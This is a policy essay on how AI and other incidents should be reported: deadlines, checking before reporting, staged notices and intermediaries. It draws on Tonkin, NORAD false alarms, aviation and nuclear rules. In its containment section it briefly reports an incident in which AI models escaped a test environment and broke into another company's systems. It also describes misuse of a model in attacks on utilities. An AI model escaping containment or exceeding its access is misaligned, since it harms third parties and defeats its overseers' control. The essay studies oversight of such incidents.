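Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, applies the argument for speed to frontier developers. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack. Afterwards, any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to report each incident to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it.

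The trigger is meant to save time by having part of the judgement made before an incident occurs. An engineer on call may not know whether an attack on a water plant could plausibly threaten national security, but can look up whether the company has claimed that its model cannot help with such an attack. The notice would contain only a brief account of the events, their effects and what the developer had done so far. In the "Rapid Response Phase" that follows, the agency would coordinate efforts to contain the harm, and the cause would be investigated later.

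Ortega illustrates this with an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that the model's safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them. Six hours after the misuse is discovered, the developer phones the agency to describe the emails and share what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid's operators and checks with them that the attack has not gone ahead, so the developer does not need to find this out before calling. The agency starts looking for the root cause 20 days after the report.

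Ortega argues for the rule largely by analogy. Nuclear power, aviation, research on dangerous organisms and frontier AI could all, at worst, kill thousands of people within months, so the reporting rules in the other three fields are promising models for AI. American airlines must notify investigators of an accident immediately. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if certain genetically engineered organisms escape containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. A 24-hour limit for AI is fairly lenient by those standards.

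The size of the worst case is a good reason to want early notice, but developers may not be able to give it reliably. A nuclear plant's staff can usually tell whether an emergency cooling system has started. It is harder to decide whether an event "weakens" a claim, and Ortega does not specify how much evidence that would take. Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would close the loophole, but the broader the claim, the more an engineer has to judge during an incident.

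Ortega's historical examples also don't all show what a fast notice achieves. US authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, which shows the value of acting before the facts are complete. But Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around 56 hours after the accident at Three Mile Island, and Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours. Both responses took longer than the proposed deadline for a first report. They are evidence that governments can reduce the harm from an accident, but only weak evidence that late notification delayed their response.

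In the invented case, the company would have discovered the incident no later than 10:10 on Saturday, when the engineer came to believe it had happened. It would have had to report by 10:10 on Sunday, five hours before it did. Ortega's proposal for an emergency telephone line, or an email address that staff monitor around the clock, could save more time, because the report sat at the agency for 17 hours, not counting the three hours the duty officer spent checking it.

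### False reports and full queues

Reporting first and correcting later works only if the correction arrives before people act on the report. On the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, it did not. According to the commission's report to the U.S. Senate, someone reported contact with a Japanese aircraft carrier after the attack began. The report was wrong, but it lent credibility to others that placed carriers south and southwest of the island, and aircraft searched those areas in vain. The Japanese had come from the north. A Japanese plane attacked a Navy aircraft about 300 miles north of the island that day, but nobody reported the encounter until the next day. Checking the carrier report might have prevented some of the searches, and reporting the encounter immediately might have redirected them.

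Too many reports can also make the recipient as slow as the chain they bypassed. The duty officer in the invented case spent three hours checking one notice, so an agency with one officer on duty at all times could check eight a day. If companies sent ten a day, 60 would be waiting after a month, and a new one would wait about a week. The governor would then learn of a real attack later than before, even though companies were meeting every deadline.

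The officer could first spend ten minutes sorting each notice, then check the most serious. Sorting ten notices would take an hour and 40 minutes and leave time for seven full checks, so the officer would have to set three aside each day. This works if the notices contain enough detail to sort by, as Ward's second message did. If they contain only a warning that something may be wrong, the officer is in much the same position as Tyler, who could not tell whether the report he had was urgent.

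## The case for checking before a report goes up

A recipient who cannot judge a report may ignore a true one, as Tyler did, or act on a false one. The case for checking first rests on the danger of acting on a false report. Senior officials seldom see the evidence behind a report, so they act on what they are told. Early reports are often wrong, because people write them while they are busy, frightened or unable to see much. A correction may arrive hours later, when the official may already have done something irreversible. In the rule for a single report, an irreversible response makes C, the cost of a false alarm, very large.

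### The Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, Maddox and a second destroyer, Turner Joy, reported another attack, and the United States bombed North Vietnam in response. The second attack never happened. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok's declassified NSA history, concluded that the North Vietnamese navy spent the night of 4 August salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

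The table combines Hanyok's times with those in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August* and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). All are in Washington time, 11 hours behind the Gulf. Pentagon officers spent part of the afternoon trying to find out whether the difference was 11 hours or 12.

| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
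| 07:15 | A Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sends a CRITIC message about a possible attack on the destroyers that night |
| 10:04 | A general at the Pentagon tells Pacific Command that the ships are under attack and that he is looking at targets for retaliation |
| 10:40 | The destroyers open fire on radar contacts; Phu Bai reports that a tug is taking the damaged torpedo boats for repair |
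| 12:35 | The shooting ends |
| 13:24 | Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, hears which targets the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend |
| 13:27 | Washington receives a message from Captain Herrick, who commands the two destroyers, doubting many of the contacts |
| 13:59 | Admiral Sharp, head of Pacific Command in Hawaii, relays the doubts by telephone |
| 14:38 | A Navy listening post in the Philippines reports the intercept behind the CRITIC message as an order about refuelling |
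| 14:48 | Herrick writes that the first ambush was certainly genuine but the rest is confusing |
| 15:33 | The NSA issues a translation in which North Vietnam appears to admit losing two ships |
| 16:08 | McNamara asks Sharp whether there might have been no attack; Sharp sees a "slight possibility" and advises waiting |
| 17:23 | Sharp cites the NSA translation and learns that McNamara is satisfied |
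| 18:07 | Sharp tells the Pentagon that he is ordering the strike |
| 23:36 | President Johnson announces the strike on television |

The first error was sent through CRITIC, the fast channel for unconfirmed warnings. The intercepted order told some boats to prepare for "military operations", a Vietnamese phrase that could also mean a long voyage, and it named no target. Analysts at Phu Bai guessed that the target was the American destroyers, and Herrick could not know that this part was a guess. His crews therefore spent the evening expecting torpedo boats, in a storm and with some of their radar not working. Sonar operators reported more than 20 torpedoes. Herrick later worked out that they had been hearing the ships' own propellers during sharp turns.

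The corrections were much slower. The Navy's post in the Philippines had read the same intercept as routine refuelling, so it gave its report a priority two levels below CRITIC, and the report came out more than seven hours after the alarm. Phu Bai's own news about the tug took less than three and a half hours, but according to Hanyok, nobody at the NSA used it to warn those who had received the first message. CRITIC left the checking to the recipient, who didn't do it this time. Urgent traffic also hindered clarification. Sharp could not reach the ships by voice, suspected that top-priority messages had overloaded the circuit, and told his staff to stop sending them.

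### Why the doubts did not stop the strike

Herrick's doubts got through the existing tiers of review, so the reports did not necessarily need another. In his message, he blamed freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. Sharp left out that recommendation when he telephoned the Pentagon, and added that the message did not weaken the other destroyer's account. Even so, Washington had the full text, McNamara asked the right question, and at 16:40 Sharp said the strike was not to go ahead until they were confident that there had been an attack.

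The NSA's translation gave them that confidence. Hanyok concludes that it combined two North Vietnamese messages, one probably about the fighting on 2 August and the other about flares and gunfire that people near the coast had seen on 4 August. The listening post in the Philippines had translated the losses as two "comrades", which became two "ships" in the NSA's version. The general on the telephone to Sharp remembered reading "comrades", but Sharp assured him that this was a different message. As a result, a discrepancy that might have exposed the mistake looked like a second piece of evidence.

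Some NSA analysts had been unsure which day the intercept referred to. They settled on 4 August because its time matched the destroyers' reports, a decision Hanyok likens to tossing a coin. McNamara was therefore using the intercept to confirm an attack that the analysts had assumed when they interpreted it. He and the Joint Chiefs listed five pieces of evidence, but two came from this translation and a third was Sharp's judgement, which also drew on it. Another tier would have received the same translation and probably found it just as convincing.

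More time for the analysts might have helped. They were working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were only a year or two out of language school. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled that everybody wanted the intercepts quickly and nobody wanted to give anyone time to analyse them. The file time on the message was about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, when the supposed battle was still going on, so the message probably did not report the outcome, but the translation did not draw attention to the timing.

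People who had not relied on the ships' radar or sonar had better evidence. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no other vessels. American listening posts had picked up a great deal of North Vietnamese naval radio traffic during the attack on 2 August, but nothing similar on 4 August. Officials in Washington gave little weight to either piece of evidence. They could explain the pilots' reports by the weather, and nobody had decided beforehand that a lack of radio traffic would be a reason to doubt an attack.

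Herrick had also suggested searching for wreckage from the air in the morning. Sharp ordered the strike at 05:07 Gulf time, close to dawn. The aircraft took off no earlier than 22:00 Washington time, almost four hours after the order, which left time to search. Waiting even longer would have done little harm, because the shooting had ended the night before and the strike was a reprisal rather than a defence. The worry McNamara voiced that evening was that he was holding up the president's television address.

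The navy made such a search the following month, after two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts on 18 September and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but ordered a search first. It found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. The comparison supports checking, but the search was not the only difference between the two cases. Congress had passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on 7 August, allowing Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, so by September he had less to gain from another strike.

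Checking also helps only if the decision-maker wants the answer. In August, Johnson was running for election against an opponent who favoured a harder line, and his officials had drafted the resolution two months before the incident. Hanyok argues that NSA staff later selected evidence to support the claim that an attack had happened, leaving nearly 90% of the relevant intelligence out of their summaries. Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, acknowledged in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) that Hanyok had strengthened the case that there was no attack, but disputed other parts of the history. Hanyok defended those parts in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Whoever is right about the later summaries, no correction could undo the strike, in which the Americans had already lost two aircraft, with one pilot killed and another captured.

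### Missile warnings that lasted minutes

False warnings of a nuclear attack could have led to war, but officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles, resolved several of them within minutes. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. The data flowed for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

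Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because test software somehow sent its data to the live displays. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person or a computer was at fault. The officers on duty did not need to know the cause, because they asked the radar sites and learned that none had detected missiles.

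Three more alarms followed in 1980, all caused by one faulty chip. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and the second, on 3 June, lasted about 30 minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained the cause to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by continuously sending messages that had zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip, worth 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos.

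At 02:26 on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The data they received directly from satellites and radar showed nothing either. The number of missiles displayed also followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Within minutes every post had concluded that the warning was false.

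The satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while the radars track the missile, so something that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. In June the sensors were working properly, and the fault was in the equipment that turned NORAD's findings into messages. Officers could tell because some sensors also had a direct channel to their command posts. If all the data had passed through the faulty equipment, a second sensor would have been much less useful.

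Even in this case, the correction lagged behind the alarm, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. After June, the officer was under orders, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers.

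The checks also kept many doubtful signals away from the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. They held only four at the next level, which brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and none at the final level, which included the president.

A false alarm nearly reached President Carter through his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A call at three in the morning woke Brzezinski with a report of 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

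These episodes ended well partly because circumstances were favourable. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that a Soviet missile test or political crisis at the same time might have made officers more likely to believe the warning. Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that officers busy tracing stray data might be slow to recognise a real attack that followed.

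### When checking is cheap

Officers at NORAD could check without much delay because they had a fast second source that did not share the first one's error. In the earlier example, where each day's delay on a true report does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 5, a two-day check is worthwhile only if the report has less than about a 5% chance of being true. A five-minute check that settles the matter is worthwhile if that chance is below about 97%. Missile warnings leave less time, since an intercontinental missile arrives about 30 minutes after launch and one from a submarine can arrive sooner, but there can still be time for a few minutes of checking.

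In the invented case, the security team spent six hours checking, largely in the company's own records. As soon as the team knew the utility's name, it could have phoned to ask what the utility's own instruments showed. That call would have taken little effort and made a false report to the governor less likely. Some AI incidents can't be checked this way. If a user appears to be getting help with a biological weapon, for example, there may be no outsider who can quickly say whether anyone is building one.

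### Why one drug report seldom suffices

Drug-safety assessors often have no quick independent source to check a report against. If a patient's liver fails after they start a medicine, the cause may be an undiagnosed infection or something else they are taking. Assessors ask whether the reaction began after the first dose, eased when the patient stopped the drug, and came back when the patient took it again, and whether anything else could explain it.

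The Naranjo scale, a ten-question form from 1981, scores how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. The assessor adds 2 points if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, 1 if it improved after the patient stopped, and 2 if no other cause is likely. The total of 5 is the minimum for "probable". If another cause could explain the reaction, the assessor subtracts 1 instead of adding the last 2, and the total of 2 means only "possible". "Definite" requires at least 9 points. Giving the patient the drug again would provide some of the best evidence, but it is often too dangerous.

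Even after a careful assessment, one patient's illness may be a coincidence. Suppose a million people take a drug, and 20 in every million people develop a certain liver disease each year anyway. Doctors would see about 20 cases a year among the drug's users even if it were harmless. The World Health Organization therefore notes that it usually takes more than one report to generate a signal, its term for information suggesting a possible new link between a drug and a harm. The number needed depends on how serious the harm is and how good the reports are. A false signal can hurt patients if it frightens them into stopping a medicine they need.

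This argument supports checking before a public warning, but it gives doctors little reason to keep a suspicion private. Drug-safety systems ask doctors to report suspected reactions without proving the cause, because only a centre that collects reports from many doctors can tell whether there are more cases than chance would produce. An AI company that sees one strange failure is in much the same position. If it waits to report until it is sure of the cause, nobody may notice that two competitors have had the same failure.

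### Containing an AI incident first

Another reason to allow more time is that the engineers who understand an AI incident well enough to report it may also be the ones trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deadlines for many incidents could be relaxed so that companies can concentrate on containing the problem and still provide the important information later. They include in this group events like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

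They still expect a small group of the most severe incidents to need a rapid response from law enforcement and others. They suggest that the law could require only a simple notice at first if a full report would interfere with containment, and a more thorough report once the company has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it. They also don't want companies to have to prove their case before reporting, and they criticise existing state laws for triggers that require too much knowledge in advance.

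Their argument is plausible for detailed reports, which can take hours of an engineer's time, though they offer no measurements of how much reporting slows containment. It is weaker for a short phone call, which someone outside the technical team could make. A longer deadline also gives more time to everyone in the chain, including people who aren't containing the incident. In the invented case, lawyers and executives held the report for 17 hours beyond the time they spent checking it, which did nothing to protect the utility.

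The argument also works best when the company can stop the harm by itself. A developer can shut down a model that is misbehaving on its own servers, but it cannot repair another company's systems or run a utility's pumps by hand. Arnold and Llerena's list of unanswered questions includes how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected parties. A victim may need a warning within minutes, even if a regulator could reasonably wait a week for the full account.

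A company also has to know which timeline applies. On Saturday morning, the engineer in the invented case did not know whether the break-in was one of the most serious incidents or one of the many that could wait, because nobody had yet found out whether the commands had reached the pumps.

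## The case for a short first notice followed by fuller reports

The engineer in the invented case could have reported on Saturday morning without deciding how serious the break-in was. A caller at 10:10 could have told the agency that a customer seemed to be attacking a water utility, and that nobody yet knew whether any command had reached a pump. By 19:10 the security team had the utility's name and evidence that commands had reached real equipment. That was enough for a second call, and an account of the cause could have waited for weeks.

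Supporters of staged reporting argue that speed and accuracy conflict mainly when a single report has to be both early and accurate. Staged reporting requires an early first notice but leaves more time to get the final account right. In between, the reporter can send updates, or retract the notice if it turns out to be wrong.

Incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity already works roughly like this. The table compares four sets of rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers safety problems in civil aviation, and *Annex 13* (2024), from the UN aviation agency ICAO, sets standards for investigating accidents. The other two are the US rules for nuclear plants and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

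| Rules | Report | Deadline | Information required on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation regulation | Individual to organisation | 72 hours from awareness | None |
| | Organisation to authority | 72 hours from awareness | None |
| | Preliminary analysis | 30 days from the individual's report | Early results, if any |
| | Final analysis | Normally three months from the individual's report | Final results |
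| Annex 13 | Notification to other countries | As quickly as possible | None |
| | Preliminary report | 30 days from the accident | Established facts only |
| | Final report | 12 months, if possible | Causes or contributing factors, if possible |
| US nuclear rules | Telephone notice | One, four or eight hours | Cause can still be unknown |
| | Written report | 60 days from discovery | Cause of each failure or error, if known |
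| NIS2 | Early warning | 24 hours from awareness | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious act |
| | Notification | 72 hours from awareness | No root cause; a first assessment of severity and impact |
| | Final report | One month after the notification | Likely root cause |

### Two sequences in aviation

The EU regulation applies to "occurrences", which are events that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and ground crew must report them. The two 72-hour limits can run one after the other, so the authority may hear nothing for six days. That would be far too slow for an emergency, but the authority uses these reports to spot hazards rather than to respond to emergencies.

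An occurrence report must include the date, place, type of event, a narrative and a risk rating. The cause is not a required field, but a pilot who suspects one can mention it in the narrative. The authority may enter "unknown" for any item it has not received and complete the field later. The risk rating is an early judgement, so the authority has to review it and correct it if necessary.

The organisation then analyses the event. Its 30 days start when the individual reports, so an organisation that takes the full 72 hours to notify the authority has 27 days left. It has to send a follow-up only if the analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, so it does not have to write a full account of every trivial event.

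Under Annex 13, which covers accidents and serious incidents, the country where an aircraft crashes notifies the countries that registered, designed and built it, and the airline's home country. ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026), a set of training slides, includes a sample notification for an airliner that hit a mountainside in the Pyrenees, killing all 63 people aboard, with bio-hazardous materials in the forward hold. Rescuers need to know about those materials immediately. The sample does not include the cause of the crash, and the country can send missing details later.

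For accidents that attract a lot of public attention, ICAO recommends publishing a written preliminary report within 30 days, covering the established facts and the investigation's progress. Countries also send a preliminary report to ICAO's accident database. According to the slides, Annex 13 does not describe what a preliminary report should contain, some countries simply update their first notification, and ICAO intends to drop the database report. Investigators who find an urgent danger shouldn't wait 30 days to report it. IFATCA's *Publication of Final Reports*, a joint position paper from the air traffic controllers' federation and other aviation bodies, notes that countries must pass on matters directly affecting safety as soon as they have the information.

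Only the final report has to cover causes, and only "if possible". If investigators cannot publish it within a year, they must issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident describing their progress and any safety issues they have found.

### A nuclear notice and its retraction

A US nuclear plant has at most an hour to call the NRC after declaring an emergency. It has four hours for events such as an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and eight for events such as the loss of a system needed to limit the effects of an accident. Staff must call again if the plant's condition gets worse or their evaluation produces important results, and must keep a line open if the NRC asks.

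The open door at Sequoyah, described earlier, shows how a retraction fits into this sequence. When staff called the NRC on 17 November 2025, they knew the control room's emergency ventilation had been out of action, but not whether an accident during that time would have endangered anyone in the room. Engineers later concluded that it would not have, and the plant withdrew the notice on 6 January, 50 days after the call.

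The facts that staff reported in November were still correct in January. The plant withdrew the notice because it had changed its judgement about whether those facts mattered. If staff had waited for the engineers, and the engineers had found a real loss of protection, the NRC would have learned about it seven weeks late. Reporting immediately required two telephone calls, one to give the notice and one to withdraw it.

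The deadline for the written report may explain the date of the retraction. The report would have been due on 16 January, and a plant that shows an event was not reportable no longer has to write one. The 60-day limit therefore gives engineers a reason to finish their analysis, but also to favor the conclusion that nothing reportable happened. The NRC guards against this by requiring the plant to explain its reasons for retracting.

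One retraction is not enough to estimate how often plants withdraw notices, and even a reliable rate would be hard to interpret. Sequoyah's notice would count as a retraction even though nothing in it was false. A very low rate might mean that plants make few mistakes, or that they wait until they are sure before calling.

### Early suspicion of an attack

NIS2 requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health to report significant cyber incidents. The only information about cause in its 24-hour warning is whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The warning also covers possible effects in other countries.

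Aviation has a similar exception. Under Annex 13, an investigator who suspects sabotage or another unlawful act must make sure the security authorities learn of it immediately, even without proof. In both cases, the suspicion would immediately change what an official does. A hacker may be attacking other companies, whereas a failed disk probably isn't a threat to anyone else. Details of how the hacker got in, such as through an unpatched server, can wait for the final report.

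### First notices that harden into fact

Critics worry that people will remember the first notice and miss the correction. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the captain commanding the American destroyers could not tell that the first warning was partly a guess, and nobody alerted him to the later report that cast doubt on it.

Sidhu and colleagues propose changes to AI incident reports that would address part of this problem. Reporters would mark details such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The agency would give each incident an identification number so staff could connect later reports to the first. The number would help an official who went looking for updates, but the captain in the Gulf had no reason to look, so an agency would also need to send each correction to everyone who had received the original. The NRC prints a retraction beneath the text of the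 original notice, so later readers see both.

Sticking to facts does not entirely solve the problem either. A preliminary report that the crew shut down an engine may be accurate, but many readers will conclude that the crew caused the crash. Investigators could leave the fact out, but then people would fill the gap with rumours. *The Timely Release of Annex 13 Final Reports* (2024), a paper from the International Society of Air Safety Investigators (ISASI), argues that early official information reduces speculation. This is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements to support it.

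Each tier also has to keep the labels when it passes a notice on. A duty officer who summarises a notice for the governor can easily drop the word "estimated", but the officer can forward a short notice whole.

### Follow-ups that arrive late or never

Aviation's record on final reports is poor. ISASI reports that the public can read a final report for 74% of fatal accidents between 1990 and 2021 involving aircraft over 5,700 kg. *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, cites a review of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023, only 63% of which had completed reports. The two figures cover different kinds of accident, so they don't show that the problem is getting worse.

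IATA, the airlines' trade association, carried out the review and suggests that accidents have become so rare that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate them. ISASI adds that some countries may have wrongly believed they did not need an ordinary investigation when they suspected a crime. The rule on anniversary statements, which ICAO made compulsory in 2010, was meant to help with delays. Since 2019, if the lead country publishes nothing, another country taking part in the investigation has also been able to start a process for releasing safety information.

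The EU's occurrence reports seem to do better. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day deadline, although many consider it too short. This doesn't show that they meet it. Still, the likely reason for the difference is that an airline depends on a regulator that can demand missing results, while ICAO has much less power over a government. An AI company reporting to a national agency would be more like the airline, if the agency tracked what was overdue.

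Missing final reports are also a weak argument for a single complete report. If countries did not have to report an accident until they had established its cause, the 75 or so accidents without completed reports might have produced no official information at all. Staged reporting would be worse only if sending a first notice made people much less likely to finish the investigation. A shortage of investigators would delay a single report just as badly.

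Reporters often wait for a reply too. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) reports that, at one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what authorities did with their reports. People who never hear back have little reason to put effort into the next report. NIS2 deals with this by requiring the authority to respond to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible.

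### The cost of reporting twice

European authorities added 291,458 occurrence reports to the EU's central database in 2019, about 800 a day, up from just over 200,000 in 2015. Some authorities told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysing them. Airlines and air navigation companies had particular trouble with the 72-hour limit. Few companies answered the Commission's questions about costs, so there is no reliable figure for what they spend on the system.

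In principle, staged reporting can take less time than requiring a full report on every possible incident. Suppose a company has 100 possible incidents a year, a first notice takes half an hour and a full report takes 40 hours. Full reports on all 100 would take 4,000 hours. If the first notices show that only ten incidents need a full report, the total is 450 hours. An agency that spent ten minutes on each notice would need about 17 hours to read them.

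The company could save another 50 hours by choosing the ten incidents itself and reporting only those. But it would have to choose before it knew much about them, and the agency would never hear about the other 90, any of which might have matched an incident at another company.

This saving depends on the first notice being short. Besides the common fields, EU occurrence reports can require the aircraft's serial number, call sign, mass group and planned destination. Some organisations told the Commission that certain compulsory fields were irrelevant to them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency disagreed about the common fields, but thought reporters should fill them in only where they apply.

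The benefit of the extra work is also hard to measure. The Commission reports that the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. It believes the regulation probably contributed, but could not separate its effect from everything else that airlines and regulators were doing. Nobody could tell from these figures how much of the benefit came from reporting in stages, because the regulation also widened the duty to report and protected people who reported.

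### First notices that lawyers have emptied

A company's lawyers may let it send a first notice on time but remove everything useful from it. The cuts that lawyers described to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods do considerable damage to a final report, which is supposed to explain the cause and suggest remedies. They matter less in a first notice, which should contain little except facts. Compulsory fields for the time, the system involved and the people affected also make it obvious when a basic fact is missing.

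Companies may still fear that a plaintiff or prosecutor will use those facts. The European Parliament and Council therefore barred authorities and organisations from using aviation occurrence reports to attribute blame or liability. Governments generally must not prosecute unintentional breaches that they discover only through a report, and employers must not punish the person who reported. These protections do not cover deliberate misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Aviation also has confidential reporting channels outside the regulator.

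Implementation has been patchy. The Commission found that 11 member states had failed to appoint the body meant to enforce the protections, and only four of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew whether their country had one. Only seven countries had any arrangement with their courts or prosecutors about the use of reports. Even so, the available evidence suggested that authorities had used the central database only for safety.

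This is encouraging, but an AI company's lawyers would still have reason for caution. The strongest protections in the EU regulation are for individual employees, and its preamble leaves national law to determine whether outsiders can bring civil suits. NIS2 provides that notifying alone does not increase an organisation's liability, but this does not keep the notice's contents out of court. Legislators who want candid first notices from AI companies could go further and prevent plaintiffs from using the notice itself as evidence, while still allowing them to obtain the underlying logs.

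### How much an AI company should say about cause

Staged reporting has begun to spread to AI, including in the EU, but people who design the forms disagree about how much information about cause a first notice should include. Ortega would leave cause out of the first notice and have the government agency investigate it later, with access to the model. Sidhu and colleagues describe frameworks from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University that instead set out detailed categories of cause from the start. The OECD's categories, for example, cover whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people misused it or relied on it too much.

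The European Commission's template is closer to Ortega's approach, since the reporter at first gives only what went wrong and the likely cause. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions like these will produce uninformative answers unless the company gets more guidance or a formal investigation follows. In their own template, the reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining it. In a separate compulsory section, the reporter then marks suspected factors, with boxes for problems with the data, the model, the user's behaviour and the company's policies, among others. The reporter can also tick "unknown".

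The best argument for asking early is that it could help an agency connect incidents. If two companies both suspect a fault in the same outside software, the agency can warn a third before either has finished its investigation. But early suspicions are often wrong, because the same symptom can have several causes, as in the Microsoft incidents described earlier. And unless the form also records the engineer's confidence, a ticked box doesn't show whether the engineer had good evidence or was guessing.

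A compromise would be to ask only about causes that affect what the agency should do in the next few hours. The first notice could ask whether someone seems to be causing the harm deliberately, and whether other companies' systems might have the same fault. In the invented case, the engineer could have answered the first question on Saturday morning and left the second blank. Later reports would give the agency the rest of the information about causes.

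This compromise depends on the later reports arriving. Sidhu and colleagues list what information to require at each stage as an open problem, and aviation's experience suggests that the answer should depend partly on how well an agency can enforce its deadlines. An agency that expects never to receive a third of its final reports has good reason to ask for suspected causes in the first notice, even if many turn out to be wrong.

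## Do intermediaries improve a report or only slow it?

A first notice can pass through as many intermediaries as a full report. If the engineer in the invented case had written a short notice on Saturday morning, it could still have waited for the same executives and sat in the same web portal. Critics of intermediaries would therefore have the person who saw the event report directly to someone who can act. Defenders reply that intermediaries can combine reports from people who each saw part of an event, keep false alarms away from busy officials, and protect employees who would not otherwise speak up.

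### Conclusions without their evidence

March and Simon's *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958) describes uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't see how strong the evidence was and has to rely on the sender. The first warning to the American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin was a conclusion sent without its evidence.

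Some of this is unavoidable, because a governor cannot read raw conversation logs. Anthony Downs, an economist who studied government agencies, pointed out that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from. An official with an hour a day for incoming reports can listen to two people who need 30 minutes each, or 20 who need three. But Downs warned that a message will change greatly if many officials condense it in turn. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) takes both points from his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

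In a passage quoted by Econlib, Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US foreign service, argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. He called this problem "whispering down the lane". Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, added that the errors often accumulate instead of cancelling out. Because officials depend on their superiors for promotion, the people at the top may end up with an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions.

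The table shows how quickly small losses can add up. Its percentages are hypothetical, but its longer chains are based on a real case. *People on People on People* (Light, 2017) counted twelve formal layers of management above American air traffic controllers in 2002, or nineteen including chiefs of staff and other gatekeepers.

| Layers | Details left if each layer keeps 95% | If each keeps 90% | If each keeps 75% |
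|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 42% |
| 6 | 74% | 53% | 18% |
| 12 | 54% | 28% | 3% |
| 19 | 38% | 14% | 0.4% |

Intermediaries similarly distort a report when they all err in the same direction. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that an attack is real, and each of twelve layers lowers that figure by a tenth of its value. The official at the top hears 23%. If six layers lower it by a tenth and six raise it by a tenth, the official hears 75%.

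An urgent message may skip many of these layers, and some kinds of information pass through them with less loss than others. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that control based on measuring results passed through three levels with little loss, while control over how people did their work showed almost no consistency between levels. The study examined managers supervising staff, not staff reporting to managers, but a measurement may likewise survive several retellings better than a judgement.

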